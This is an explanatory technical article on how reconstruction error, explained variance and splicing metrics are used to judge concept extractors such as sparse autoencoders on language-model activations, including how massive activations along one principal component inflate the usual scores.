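# Reconstruction error as a fidelity check for concepts extracted from language models

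## What does a concept extractor do, and why rebuild the activations?

A concept extractor takes the numbers a language model computes internally and rewrites them as a short list of components that a person can hope to name, such as "text in Arabic script" or "part of a company name". It then rebuilds the original numbers from that list as closely as it can. The reconstruction error is the gap between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones, and it measures how much the extractor loses. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, routinely report it as evidence that an extractor's description of the model left little out.

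### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector the model holds at one layer for one token.

Many extractors work on activations from the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear projection and adds its output back in. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. The stream may have anywhere from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large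 ones.

There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of such a vector to match concepts in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. Some other parts of a transformer do have coordinates that stand out, such as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer. Its units, called neurons, each pass separately through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A match between single neurons and single concepts is therefore at least possible.

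It is also rare. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One hypothesised cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also put forward this hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

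Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a network to compress five artificial input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each property was usually absent, it stored more than two, at angles that made them interfere slightly. This worked because two properties seldom occurred together, so the interference seldom mattered. The networks were small and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

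Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron fires for more than one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two kinds, even though there is no superposition.

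Whatever the cause, researchers have responded by looking for directions in activation space instead of neurons. A *feature* here is a direction that an extraction method has learned, together with a coefficient for how strongly it is present in a given activation. A *concept* is what a person says the feature stands for. One feature that Bricken and colleagues extracted seems to detect Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron most correlated with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

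### Encoder, decoder, dictionary

Extraction methods differ a good deal in how they find features, but most share one form. An *encoder*, written t, turns an activation a into a list of coefficients c₁, c₂, …, cₖ. A *decoder*, written t⁻¹, turns the coefficients back into a vector, by adding up the feature directions in those proportions:

a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ

Here d₁ to dₖ are the feature directions, which together form the *dictionary*, and b is a fixed offset that only some methods include. The notation t⁻¹ comes from *Concepts Reconstruction Metrics*, a documentation page for the Interpreto software library, which is discussed below. The notation is slightly inaccurate, because a true inverse would return the original a exactly and leave no error to measure.

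Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that the main extraction methods solve versions of a single problem. Their experiments were on image classifiers, but the algebra does not depend on the type of model. The rows of a matrix A are activations, the rows of U are their coefficients, and the columns of V are the feature directions. Every method chooses U and V to minimize the squared error between UVᵀ and A, but the methods differ in which U and V they allow.

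K-means represents each activation with exactly one feature, whose coefficient is one. The algorithm sorts activations into k clusters, moves each cluster's centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The centres are the dictionary, and the reconstruction of each activation is its nearest centre. An activation that mixes two concepts is still assigned to only one cluster.

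Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to one another. It first finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. PCA encodes an activation by projecting it onto each direction, which gives one coefficient per direction. Nearly all the coefficients are nonzero and many are negative, so a reader has a long list of positive and negative contributions to interpret. PCA can miss a pattern present to the same degree in every activation, because such a pattern contributes no variation.

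Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V. Features can then only add to one another, not cancel, which tends to make them resemble parts of a whole. Strictly speaking, NMF needs non-negative activations, such as the outputs of a ReLU. For residual-stream activations, which can be positive or negative, a variant called Semi-NMF requires only the coefficients to be non-negative.

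A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the matrix algebra with a small neural network. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder subtracts the offset from the activation, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a second offset and applies ReLU. The decoder is the weighted sum above. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from their 512 neurons. With so many directions available, infinitely many combinations would rebuild the same activation, so the method chooses among them by favoring sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. Other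 SAEs cap the number of active features instead.

All four methods minimise reconstruction error while they learn, so a low error afterwards partly shows that the optimisation worked. Shu and colleagues therefore classify reconstruction error as a "structural" metric, one that tests whether an SAE behaves as it was trained to, and group "functional" metrics separately.

### A small example by hand

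Take an activation with three coordinates, a = (2, 2, 1), and a dictionary of two features, each of length one: d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). There is no offset. Because the two directions are at right angles, the best coefficient for each is its dot product with a:

- c₁ = 1 × 2 = 2
- c₂ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from the activation a leaves the error vector (0, 0.8, −0.6). Its squared length is 1, compared with 9 for a.

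Suppose someone has inspected many texts and labelled d₁ "legal language" and d₂ "past tense". The explanation of this activation is then "legal language" and "past tense", each at strength 2. The activation (2, 0.4, 2.2) has the same two coefficients, so it gets the same explanation. But if a later layer takes its input along the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), it receives 1 from the first activation and −1 from the second. The model can therefore treat the two tokens quite differently, and the two coefficients don't show why.

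Everything a researcher says with an extractor's help (which features are active, what they stand for, which of them matter for an answer) comes from the coefficients. The coefficients determine only the reconstruction, but the model computes with the original activations. Anything missing from the reconstruction is therefore missing from the explanation too, and the labels don't show what is missing, so researchers check the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues reasoned similarly that, since their goal was to explain what the MLP layer does, the error in rebuilding its activations should be low.

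### Three questions that come apart

The toy example shows that we can use a low error to answer only one of at least three questions about quality.

Reconstruction error measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation a, and computing it requires only those two vectors. In the example, one ninth of the squared length of a is missing from the reconstruction.

To test whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, researchers substitute it for the original activation and run the later layers. The effect depends on the error's direction as well as its size. A layer that takes its input along (1, 0, 0) is unaffected because it receives 2 from both the original and the reconstruction, but one that takes its input along (0, 0.8, −0.6) receives 0 from the reconstruction instead of 1.

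*Are the features meaningful?* If we replace the dictionary with the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction and the behaviour are both perfect, but the features are just the coordinates that extraction was supposed to improve on. Conversely, a dictionary containing only the Arabic-script feature would rebuild almost nothing, though the feature would be just as readable. A feature can also make sense to a person because it tracks a pattern in the text, even though the model doesn't use it. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility about their own features and tested it separately, by removing features and observing how the predictions changed.

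Their criteria for a useful decomposition treat these matters separately. They wanted to know when each feature is active and what it does to later computation, and they wanted the features to account for a significant part of the layer's function, as measured by the model's own loss. They also looked for a single number that could summarize all this, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but reported finding none that was satisfactory. Instead, they combined manual inspection of features, counts of how often features fire, reconstruction error, and tests on toy models where the right answer was known in advance. Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so evaluation has to rely on indirect measures, as Shu and colleagues note.

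### Where the check sits in current tools

Interpreto, an open-source Python library for explaining language models, shows how settled the practice has become. Poché, Mullor and colleagues presented it in the system demonstrations at ACL 2026, a major computational linguistics conference (*Interpreto*, 2026). Their preprint, also titled *Interpreto* (2025), describes a four-step workflow: split the model at some layer and collect activations, learn a dictionary from them, label the features, and estimate how much each one contributes to the output. The library includes all four extraction methods described above and several variants. Users can also treat individual neurons as the concepts, which is the coordinate-axis dictionary of the previous paragraphs.

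One of the preprint's demonstrations uses Semi-NMF to learn 20 features from the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 100 news articles. A second language model then names the features, with names such as "Market Focus", "Acronym Prefixes" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". The run takes under three minutes on a single graphics card. The names are plausible, but they don't show whether the 20 features capture most of what the activations contain or only a small part of it.

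For that the library has metrics. Interpreto's *Concept Explanation Metrics*, the overview page in the documentation, sorts those for the dictionary and its coefficients by the property they are meant to test:

| Property | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the rebuilt activations match the originals? | MSE (mean squared error), FID, or a custom distance |
| Complexity | How many features does it take to describe an activation? | Sparsity, sparsity ratio |
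| Stability | Does a second training run give the same dictionary? | Stability |

MSE compares each activation with its own reconstruction, while FID compares the whole distribution of activations with the distribution of reconstructions. To measure stability, Interpreto's *Concepts Dictionary Metrics* describes training several dictionaries, for instance from different random seeds, pairing their features by the angle between them, and averaging the agreement. None of the three properties is directly about meaning, though low complexity is supposed to help with it. The preprint also lists ConSim, a metric of how useful an explanation is overall.

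"Faithfulness" is too strong a word for what the first row of the table contains. Interpreto's documentation also describes a comparison closer to the model's behaviour, using the logits, which are the scores a language model assigns to each possible next token. But in the code as documented in December 2025, choosing that option raised an error, and only the comparison between activations ran.

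## How is the error computed, and what can a good score hide?

Write â for the reconstruction of an activation a. The error is the vector a − â, and its squared length ‖a − â‖² adds up the squared differences over all coordinates. The *mean squared error* (MSE) averages this over the N activations in a test set:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖a − â‖²

In the example above, where a = (2, 2, 1) and â = (2, 1.2, 1.6), the squared length of the error is 1. Some programs also divide by the number of coordinates, which would give 1/3. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of ½ in front. These constants don't reflect the quality of the reconstruction, but anyone comparing two published MSEs needs to know which ones were used.

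Squaring gives large errors extra weight. One error of length 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of length 1, so a few badly reconstructed tokens can account for most of the average.

MSE also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation and every reconstruction by 10 raises the MSE by a factor of 100, although the reconstruction is no worse. Activation scale differs between models, and between layers of the same model because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of more and more layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and measured the errors. Excluding one direction that needs separate treatment, the MSE on ordinary tokens was 576 in GPT-2 and 385 in Pythia-1.4B. Despite their higher MSE, the GPT-2 SAEs miss a smaller share of the variation in the activations, about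 14% compared with 23% in Pythia-1.4B, because GPT-2's activations vary more.

### Dividing by the variance

The usual remedy is to compare the extractor with a trivial method that ignores its input and always returns the mean activation ā. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the ratio of the two errors:

FVU = Σ ‖a − â‖² / Σ ‖a − ā‖²

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a reconstruction no better than the mean has an FVU of 1. Worse reconstructions score above 1, which happens in practice. *Explained variance* is 1 − FVU, so an FVU of 0.004 means 99.6% of the variance is explained. If all the activations become ten times longer, both sums grow by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies an SAE to image activations, uses explained variance as its main measure for this reason.

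Subtracting the mean in the denominator can change the score a lot. Suppose an extractor returns (10, 0) for both of the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each squared error is 1 and each squared length is 101, so the error is about 1% of the squared length, even though the extractor has lost the only difference between the two activations. Their mean is (10, 0), so each squared distance from the mean is also 1. The FVU is therefore 1 and the explained variance is zero.

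Many researchers also subtract the mean from the activations before training (centring). For a given reconstruction, this leaves the MSE unchanged because the mean cancels out of a − â. But centring does affect what the SAE learns. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that an SAE trained on centred activations learns features for variation around the average pattern and needs none for an offset that all the examples share.

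Normalising activations by a single constant, such as their average length, changes the MSE but not the FVU, while dividing each activation by its own length changes both. Chaudhry and colleagues use the second method to keep the scale consistent across models. If one activation was a hundred times longer than another, the two then count equally. The original lengths are lost unless the program stores them separately, and an FVU computed after this step isn't comparable with one computed before it.

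### Angles and distributions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between a and â. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the hand-worked example it is 8 / (3 × 2.83), about 0.94. Halving both coefficients makes the decoder return (1, 0.6, 0.8), which leaves the cosine at 0.94 but raises the squared error from 1 to 3.

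This insensitivity to length is a particular drawback for SAEs. The common sparsity penalty increases with the size of each coefficient, which Chaudhry and colleagues say makes SAEs systematically underestimate coefficients. Cosine similarity would miss this shrinkage if all the coefficients shrank by the same proportion. A shared offset also distorts the cosine. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but without the shared 10 they would point in opposite directions. Delisle and Tan cite Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a few outlying coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's word representations.

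Interpreto's FID, which compares whole distributions, is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For two sets with equal numbers of points on a line, it can be computed by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between corresponding values. If three activations have the values 1, 2 and 3, and an extractor rebuilds them as 3, 1 and 2, the sorted lists are identical, so the Wasserstein distance is zero even though every reconstruction is wrong and the MSE is 2. The FID can show that an extractor never produces activations in some region of activation space, but it doesn't measure whether each token got its own activation back, which is what matters for explaining a particular output.

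FID usually stands for Fréchet inception distance, a score for image generators that compares the means and covariances of two sets of image features. Readers who know that score may expect that calculation here.

Interpreto's "MSE" also differs from its name. In the December 2025 documentation the formula is

Σ ‖t⁻¹(t(a)) − a‖

with no square and no division by N. Testing on twice as many tokens would roughly double it. Leaving out the square can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one extractor makes errors of length 2 and 2 on two tokens, and another makes errors of 0.5 and 3.4. The unsquared sums are 4 and 3.9, which favours the second extractor, but the mean squared errors are 4 and about 5.9, which favours the first. The documentation is not quite consistent either. The metric calls a function described as the Euclidean distance between two tensors, which, taken literally, is the square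 root of all the squared errors added together. A separate function averages the distance over samples. None of these is the MSE defined above, so a user who wants to compare results with published ones should compute the MSE or FVU directly. Interpreto's own overview warns that the choice of distance has a big effect on what is measured.

| Measure | What it computes | What makes no difference to it |
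|---|---|---|
| MSE | Average squared length of the error | The direction of the error |
| FVU, explained variance | MSE relative to always predicting the mean | The direction of the error, the overall scale |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between activation and reconstruction | The length of the reconstruction |
| Wasserstein distance | How far apart the two sets of vectors are | Which reconstruction belongs to which activation |

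### Massive activations

FVU is the best of these measures for comparing models, but it weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. This can make the score misleading when the variation is very uneven. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of their ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

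The cause is a small number of *massive activations*, unusually large values that early MLP blocks write into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. According to earlier work that Delisle and Tan build on, these values can be mostly independent of the input, and they draw attention towards their tokens. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of the tokens that Delisle and Tan examined had very long activations, yet PC1 held 97% of the variance. When they left out the first position of each text, PC1's share fell to 4%.

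PC1 is important to the model but carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coefficient with its overall average and let the model continue. The next-token loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In a second version, they replaced the coefficient with its average at the same token position. The loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and rose by only 0.004 in GPT-2, so in those two models knowing the token's position is nearly enough to replace the coefficient. Qwen-2.5-7B was an exception, with a loss of 4.44.

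They also trained simple classifiers on GPT-2's activations to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion. Average accuracy was 80% with or without PC1, but 38% from PC1 alone, which is not much better than guessing. This partly justifies calling everything outside PC1 "content", although the name implies more than their definition of content variance, which is simply the variance in all the other directions.

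### Splitting the score

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the total variance T. Split each error vector into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras the two squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error, so summed over the test set:

total error = (error along PC1) + (error outside PC1)

The variance along PC1 is w₁T and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁)T. Define FVU_PC1 as the error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and FVU_content likewise for everything else. Substituting these and dividing by T gives

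FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, since so much of the training loss depends on it. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

For GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97 and the SAEs explain about 99.6% of the variance. The content error is therefore about 0.004 / 0.03, or 13%. Delisle and Tan measured 14.1%, and the difference comes from rounding the inputs. Across nine models, the approximation matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%.

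An extractor could use one coefficient per token to rebuild PC1 perfectly and return the mean in every other direction. Its explained variance would be exactly w₁, which is 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained, as usually reported | Content variance left unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
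| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Delisle and Tan measured these results on held-out text, with 64 active features per token. FVU, the usual score, ranks the Qwen SAEs first and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs last, but outside PC1 the Qwen SAEs are the worst of the six. FVU was meant to make models comparable, but here it mostly reflects how much of each model's activation variance lies along PC1.

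An SAE can leave a third of the content unexplained and still do better than PCA. Delisle and Tan compared the two methods, allowing each 64 coefficients outside PC1. Even when PCA could choose the 64 largest coefficients separately for each token, it left 36% of the content unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs left 14% and 32% on the same activations. They had learned a good deal that PCA didn't find, though far less than a reader would expect from the 99.96% score.

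Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, a vision transformer, PC1 held 96% of the variance in image-patch activations, and SAEs with a total FVU of 1.3% had a content FVU of 34%. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an explained variance of 0.9978 and concludes that the features preserve most of the information in the activations. That conclusion holds only if no single direction accounts for most of the variance.

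### Dictionaries that other researchers use

Few people train their own SAEs, because several groups have released large collections. Delisle and Tan computed total and content FVU for a sample of these released SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two measures were nearly equal, with median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the later Gemma 3 models, the median ratio was 2.1.

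A median across layers can hide a bad layer. In Gemma Scope, the ratio for Gemma-2-9B was about 1.04 at layer 9 and 1.05 at layer 35, but 1.56 at layer 21, where one dictionary explained 82% of the total variance and only 72% of the content. The ratio hardly depended on the dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was 1.246 for all four dictionaries tested, although they differed fourfold in size and twofold in the number of active features. The formula predicts this, because 1/(1 − w₁) depends only on the activations. A better SAE will have a lower content error, but the usual score will still understate that error by the same factor.

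Ratios near 1 have several explanations, and they don't all have the same consequences.

**Token selection.** For Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, the evaluation excludes the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In some models, most of the massive activations occur at these tokens. Excluding the first position lowers PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%.

**Normalisation.** OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries work on activations that have been centred and scaled to equal length. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio for the same dictionary as 1.03 in the normalised space and 10.9 in the original space.

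**Filtering by length.** The developers of Qwen Scope dropped activations of extreme length from the training data, but didn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, and the ratios, which had been between 92 and 220, fell to about 1.03.

The Qwen Scope SAEs do very badly on the tokens that filtering removes, because they never trained on anything like them. At layer 7, the total FVU with all tokens included was above 1, which is worse than returning the mean. At layer 18, one SAE with 50 active features left 33% of the variance unexplained on filtered text and only 23% on unfiltered text, so including the difficult tokens seemed to improve the score. But its content FVU rose from 0.34 to 20.8. The long activations had added a large amount of variance along PC1,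 which the SAE rebuilt fairly well. This outweighed the errors in the other directions, even though those errors were many times larger than the content itself.

Normalising and filtering activations make the published error less misleading, but they do little to help the SAE recover content. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations scaled to length one, and undid the scaling before measuring the error. The content error was 13.8%, against 13.7% without scaling. A related normalisation on Qwen-2.5-7B raised the content error from 32% to 47%. Training on length-filtered activations gave a GPT-2 SAE that was slightly better on ordinary tokens and useless on the rest. Over all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, and the model's loss with its reconstructions put in was 5.3 instead of 4.1.

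### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

Delisle and Tan designed a repair, which they call bypass, to do that. They compute PC1 from the centred training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on the remainder. When they need a full reconstruction, they add the removed component and the mean back to the SAE's output.

On Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the content error by about a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%. Splicing damage, meaning the rise in next-token loss when reconstructions replace the original activations, fell by 44%. On the other models, the content error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its former value, and the splicing damage by 0.6% to 10.6%.

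The gain comes from freeing features that were needed to represent PC1. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each token (here, k = 64). On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 coefficients in the standard SAEs went to features partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the content. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which probably explains part of Qwen's unusually large gain.

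Bypass has one extra coefficient, PC1's, in addition to the SAE's 64. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 coefficients so that the totals matched, 99% of the improvement remained for Qwen-2.5-7B, and between 68% and 80% remained for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

Total FVU is even less informative for an SAE with bypass. The program copies the PC1 component straight from the activation that the SAE is supposed to explain, so that component always matches perfectly. Only the content error measures what the SAE has learned.

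### Same score, different dictionary

PC1 causes a further problem that no reconstruction score can reveal. SAE training starts from random numbers, so a different seed gives a somewhat different dictionary. Delisle and Tan tested the expectation that the features that matter most to the model turn up in every run. They set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction and ranked the features by how much the loss rose. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

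In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. Top-ranked features were also less likely than random ones to have a match in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models. In the two Gemma models, where the first principal component (PC1) is less dominant, around 90% of the top 50 had a match.

A little geometry explains why. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction at right angles to it. An SAE can represent an activation of length s along v with a single feature pointing along v. It can also use two features, each 60 degrees away from v, one leaning towards u and the other leaning away:

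d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u  and  d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

With a coefficient of s on each, the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly sv. Any other choice of u also works, as do other angles, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error here. The dictionary a run learns depends on the seed.

The high ranking follows from the same arithmetic. Removing d₊ breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of 0.87s along u, a direction in which the activation had no component. For massive activations, s is huge, and so is the error. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this alone produced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss.

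The single aligned feature's one advantage is that it needs a coefficient of s, while the pair needs s + s. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize the size of their coefficients. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on size to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred across random seeds rose from 6% to 95%, while the content error stayed at 13.9%. The two sets of SAEs are practically identical in reconstruction and sparsity, yet a researcher who studied the most important features of an SAE trained without the penalty would mostly be looking at accidents of the random seed.

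Bypass has a similar effect. In the models with the problem, it raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers with an existing dictionary can get most of this improvement without retraining by leaving features partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. Neither method makes the whole dictionary more stable. The share of all features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%.

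### Whitening

Bypass deals with one direction, but the remaining content FVU is still an average weighted by variance, so the next-largest directions count most. *Whitening* tries to give every direction equal weight. It expresses each centred activation in terms of its principal components and divides each coefficient by √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along that component. All the components then have a variance of 1, so the squared error of an SAE trained on them weights an error in a low-variance direction as heavily as a proportional error in a high-variance one.

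Dividing by √λᵢ alone would greatly amplify directions that contain almost nothing but noise, so Delisle and Tan divided by √(λᵢ + ε), with ε set to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside PC1 amounts to about 0.1% of the variance, so at most a dozen or so directions can have a variance above ε. The divisor is nearly constant for the rest. Regularised whitening in that model therefore mainly reduces the weight of PC1, by a factor of about 10,000.

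On Qwen-2.5-7B, the whitened SAE reduced content error by 39% compared with the standard SAE, slightly more than bypass did with the same number of coefficients (38%). But its total error was 2.4 times as high as the standard SAE's. The formula for splitting the score shows that the increase came from PC1, where the whitened SAE missed about 0.07% of the variance and the standard SAE missed almost none. Because PC1 holds nearly all the variance, this small miss accounts for roughly three quarters of the new total error.

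The standard SAE explained slightly more variance than the whitened one, 99.96% against 99.90%. But when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model's loss was 2.505 with the standard SAE and 2.465 with the whitened one, which was almost identical to the loss with the SAE bypassed. Choosing between these SAEs by total error would mean picking the one that did worse on both content and behaviour.

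Whitening didn't help everywhere. On GPT-2 it lowered the content error only from 13.7% to 13.4%, and the loss with reconstructions substituted in got slightly worse. On Gemma-2-2B it made almost no difference. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, which found that whitening made individual SAE features better at predicting labels but made the reconstruction less accurate.

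### Where the problem is smaller

The most extreme of these figures come from middle layers, and PC1's share varies greatly with depth. In Pythia-160M it is 5% for the initial token vectors, 59% after layer 2, above 90% from layers 3 to 7, and 45% at layer 10. In Pythia-1.4B it is only 11% at the final layer, where 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any repair. In untrained versions of Pythia-160M with random weights, PC1's share was 4 to 5% at every layer, so its dominance results from training.

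Delisle and Tan's SAEs are also small by current standards. The pair trained them on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and gave most models a dictionary only four times as wide as the activation. Larger dictionaries would reduce the error. Doubling the width on GPT-2 lowered the content error from 14.9% to 13.1% in one experiment, and allowing 128 active features instead of 64 lowered it to 11.3%.

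Text length also matters, perhaps more than anything else on this list. Delisle and Tan cut each Wikipedia paragraph off at 128 tokens, so first tokens, with their massive activations, made up an unusually large part of the data. They tested one released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. With 128-token texts, PC1 held 88% of the variance and the SAE explained 97.6% of the total. With 2,049-token texts, those figures fell to 33% and 88.1%. Yet the SAE reconstructed the content slightly better on the longer texts, missing 17.8% of it instead of 19.4%.

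## How much does behaviour change when reconstructions are put in?

Researchers put the reconstructions into the running model and compare its predictions with the original ones. This method, called *splicing*, shows how much the part missing from the reconstructions affects the predictions, which MSE and FVU don't measure.

### From reconstruction to prediction

Splicing takes two runs over the same text:

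1. Run the model normally and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again up to the chosen layer and collect the activation at every token.
3. Encode each activation, then decode the coefficients into a reconstruction.
4. Overwrite the activations with the reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and record the new probabilities.

Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the prediction at the 200th token depends on all 200 reconstructions. The effect also depends on which activations are reconstructed. A reconstruction of the residual stream replaces everything that the later layers receive, while a reconstruction of one MLP block's output replaces only one of the terms added to that stream.

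*Delta loss* is the simplest comparison. A language model's next-token loss (its cross-entropy) is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Writing L for this average,

delta loss = L_spliced − L_clean

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the report on Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses delta loss as its primary measure of fidelity and FVU as its secondary one.

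*Loss recovered* puts the same result on a percentage scale. It needs a third run, with zeros in place of the activation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as substituting zeros scores 0%. The measure is still common, and Mendoza-Smith (2026) uses this formula in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

*KL divergence* takes in the whole set of predictions. If pᵢ is the original probability of token i and qᵢ is its probability after splicing, then

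KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. KL is zero only if all the probabilities are unchanged, and it is never negative.

### Why 97% recovered can be a poor result

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 normally, 12.0 with the residual stream set to zero, and 3.3 with reconstructions put in. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7%. The reconstructions also raise perplexity from 20 to 27, an increase of 35%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

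With the same clean and zeroed losses, other results look like this:

| Spliced loss | Delta loss | Loss recovered | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 0.05 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 96.7% | 35% |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 88.9% | 172% |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 77.8% | 639% |

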